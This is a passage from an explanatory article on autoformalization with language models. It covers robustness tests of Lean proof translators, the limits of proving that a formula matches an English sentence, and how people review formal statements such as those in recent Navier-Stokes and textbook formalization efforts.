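The count of 12 is uncertain. The paper lists 14 different encodings of the anticoagulant requirement, but five translations can produce at most five. The researchers may have counted the separate assertions within each translation, in which case some requirements might have been flagged only because they have several parts.

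All five translations can contain the same misreading, and so can the translations from Amazon's three models. For example, VERIMED's formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so none of them can fully express that a pump stops and stays stopped.

The researchers also turned the formulas back into English and then into formulas again. All 64 new formulas were equivalent to the old ones. This is limited evidence that the formulas match the original text, because a misread requirement would pass too. The English version would contain the misreading, and the second formula would reproduce it.

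### Rewording and altering the text

If two texts mean the same thing, their formal translations should too. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, using 744 mathematical problems and their proofs. Two language models each reworded every problem and its proof in two ways, freely and as numbered steps, which gave five versions including the original. Seven systems translated every version into Lean. A translation counted as correct if Lean accepted it and a model judge found that both the theorem and the proof matched the text.

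Rewording changed the results for every system. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's share of correct translations rose from 1.2% to 12.7% with one rewording, while the share for ProofBridge, a system built for translating proofs, fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with two of them. ProofBridge scored 4.1 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original texts but lower on all four rewordings. Part of this variation is chance, since each system translated each version only once. When ProofBridge was tested again with eight translations per version, the effect of wording was small but consistent.

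A user can apply the same idea to a single text by rewording it and checking whether the translation's meaning changes. Passing this test isn't enough, because a translator that always corrects the same error will also give consistent results. Gui and colleagues therefore also altered one number or symbol to change the text's meaning.

Most systems ignored these changes when they were in the proof. Among translations that clearly contained either the original or the altered version, the four general theorem provers and Gemini followed the change only 6.3% of the time on average. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built for the task, followed it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. In one proof, the researchers changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", but ProofBridge still wrote 4 = 2². Systems followed changes to the theorem more often than changes to the proof. ProofBridge followed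 theorem changes about 80% of the time on one set of problems.

The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged the corrections. Lean can't prove that 4 = 5², so a faithful translator would have had to leave a gap in the proof. Gui and colleagues suggest that explicitly rewarding the preservation of errors, through prompts or training, might help. A model judge assigned the labels, but deciding whether a translation contains 2² or 5² is easier than judging its overall meaning.

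Changing a text's wording and changing its meaning make a better test together than either does alone. A faithful translation should keep the same meaning when only the wording changes, and its meaning should change when the text's does. The combined test can still miss a misreading that persists through both changes, such as DeepSeek-R1's reading of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Rewording that text as "one of Max's designs" might well produce the same mistake.

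### Why no proof can close the gap

A formal proof can only relate formulas to other formulas, so it cannot show that `refund(kettle)` means the same as the sentence "You will get a full refund." Someone who wanted to prove this would first have to translate the sentence into a second formula, G. A solver might then prove that `refund(kettle)` and G are equivalent, but that would not show that G means the same as the sentence, and a third translation would raise the same question.

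A program can prove that a model's formula matches an expert's reference translation, but it can't prove that the expert interpreted the original sentence correctly. The sentence has no formal meaning to compare with until someone assigns one.

This argument differs from the one about polynomial equations, where the meaning of the text is fixed and the difficulty is that no program can answer the mathematical question in every case. Here, even if a machine could answer every mathematical question, someone would still have to specify whether "200 to 400 mL/min" includes 200. The engineers who wrote that range may never have considered this, in which case there is no intended answer to recover and someone has to choose one.

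Agreement between independent translations is still useful evidence. A shop could also avoid errors in translating its policy by publishing formulas that override the English version. But Dana's question and the chatbot's answer would still be in English, and the formulas might not do what the owner wanted.

The Lean reference manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean can check only the first. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can give any complicated statement the name `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine the natural numbers so that an unrelated statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

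### What a person can check

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's recent Lean version of the proof takes 13 million lines, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Nobody can compare that much code with a written proof, but a mathematician who knows Lean can read the formal statement in a minute. If the statement is right and uses the standard definitions, the mathematician can leave the rest of the checking to Lean's kernel.

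Tools can reduce how much a person has to read to check a formal statement. In one benchmark listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a single file contains the statement, and a program called Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Lean's manual recommends Comparator for proofs that may be untrustworthy, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI's code repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* also includes instructions for using Comparator.

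Reading a short statement can expose errors quickly. In January 2026, before OpenAI's announcement, Tomas Skrivan told other Lean users on Lean Zulip (2026) that he thought another project's formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong. He pointed out that the time T in its definition of a solution was a real number. He was presumably objecting that real numbers are finite, while the problem asks about solutions that last forever.

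The reader also has to look up the definitions. The line with `sInf` seems to define the least number of a certain kind, but a reader who doesn't know what the function does with an empty set will miss the problem. People make mistakes in this work too, as the many wrong formulas in FOLIO show.

A long chain of reasoning is much harder to review, because each step has its own translation. If each translation has a 99% chance of being faithful and errors are independent, a 100-step chain has only about a 37% chance of being translated faithfully throughout. The reviewer also has to compare every formal step with its sentence, including steps that look obvious. The researchers who compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code describe this comparison as "delicate and highly time consuming", and they present only two discrepancies in detail.

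Large collections of short statements have the same problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 formal declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. For one book, Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. An expert who looked could see each error, but a few volunteers cannot check 45,000 declarations.

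How much a person has to review therefore depends on what the check is for. Someone who wants to know whether Dana gets a refund can review the rule, the facts and the conclusion, and let a solver find its own proof. Checking whether the chatbot reasons well requires a person to review the translation of every step.

Even an accurate formal statement may not address the question people cared about. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes theorem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as one version of the official prize problem does. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole.
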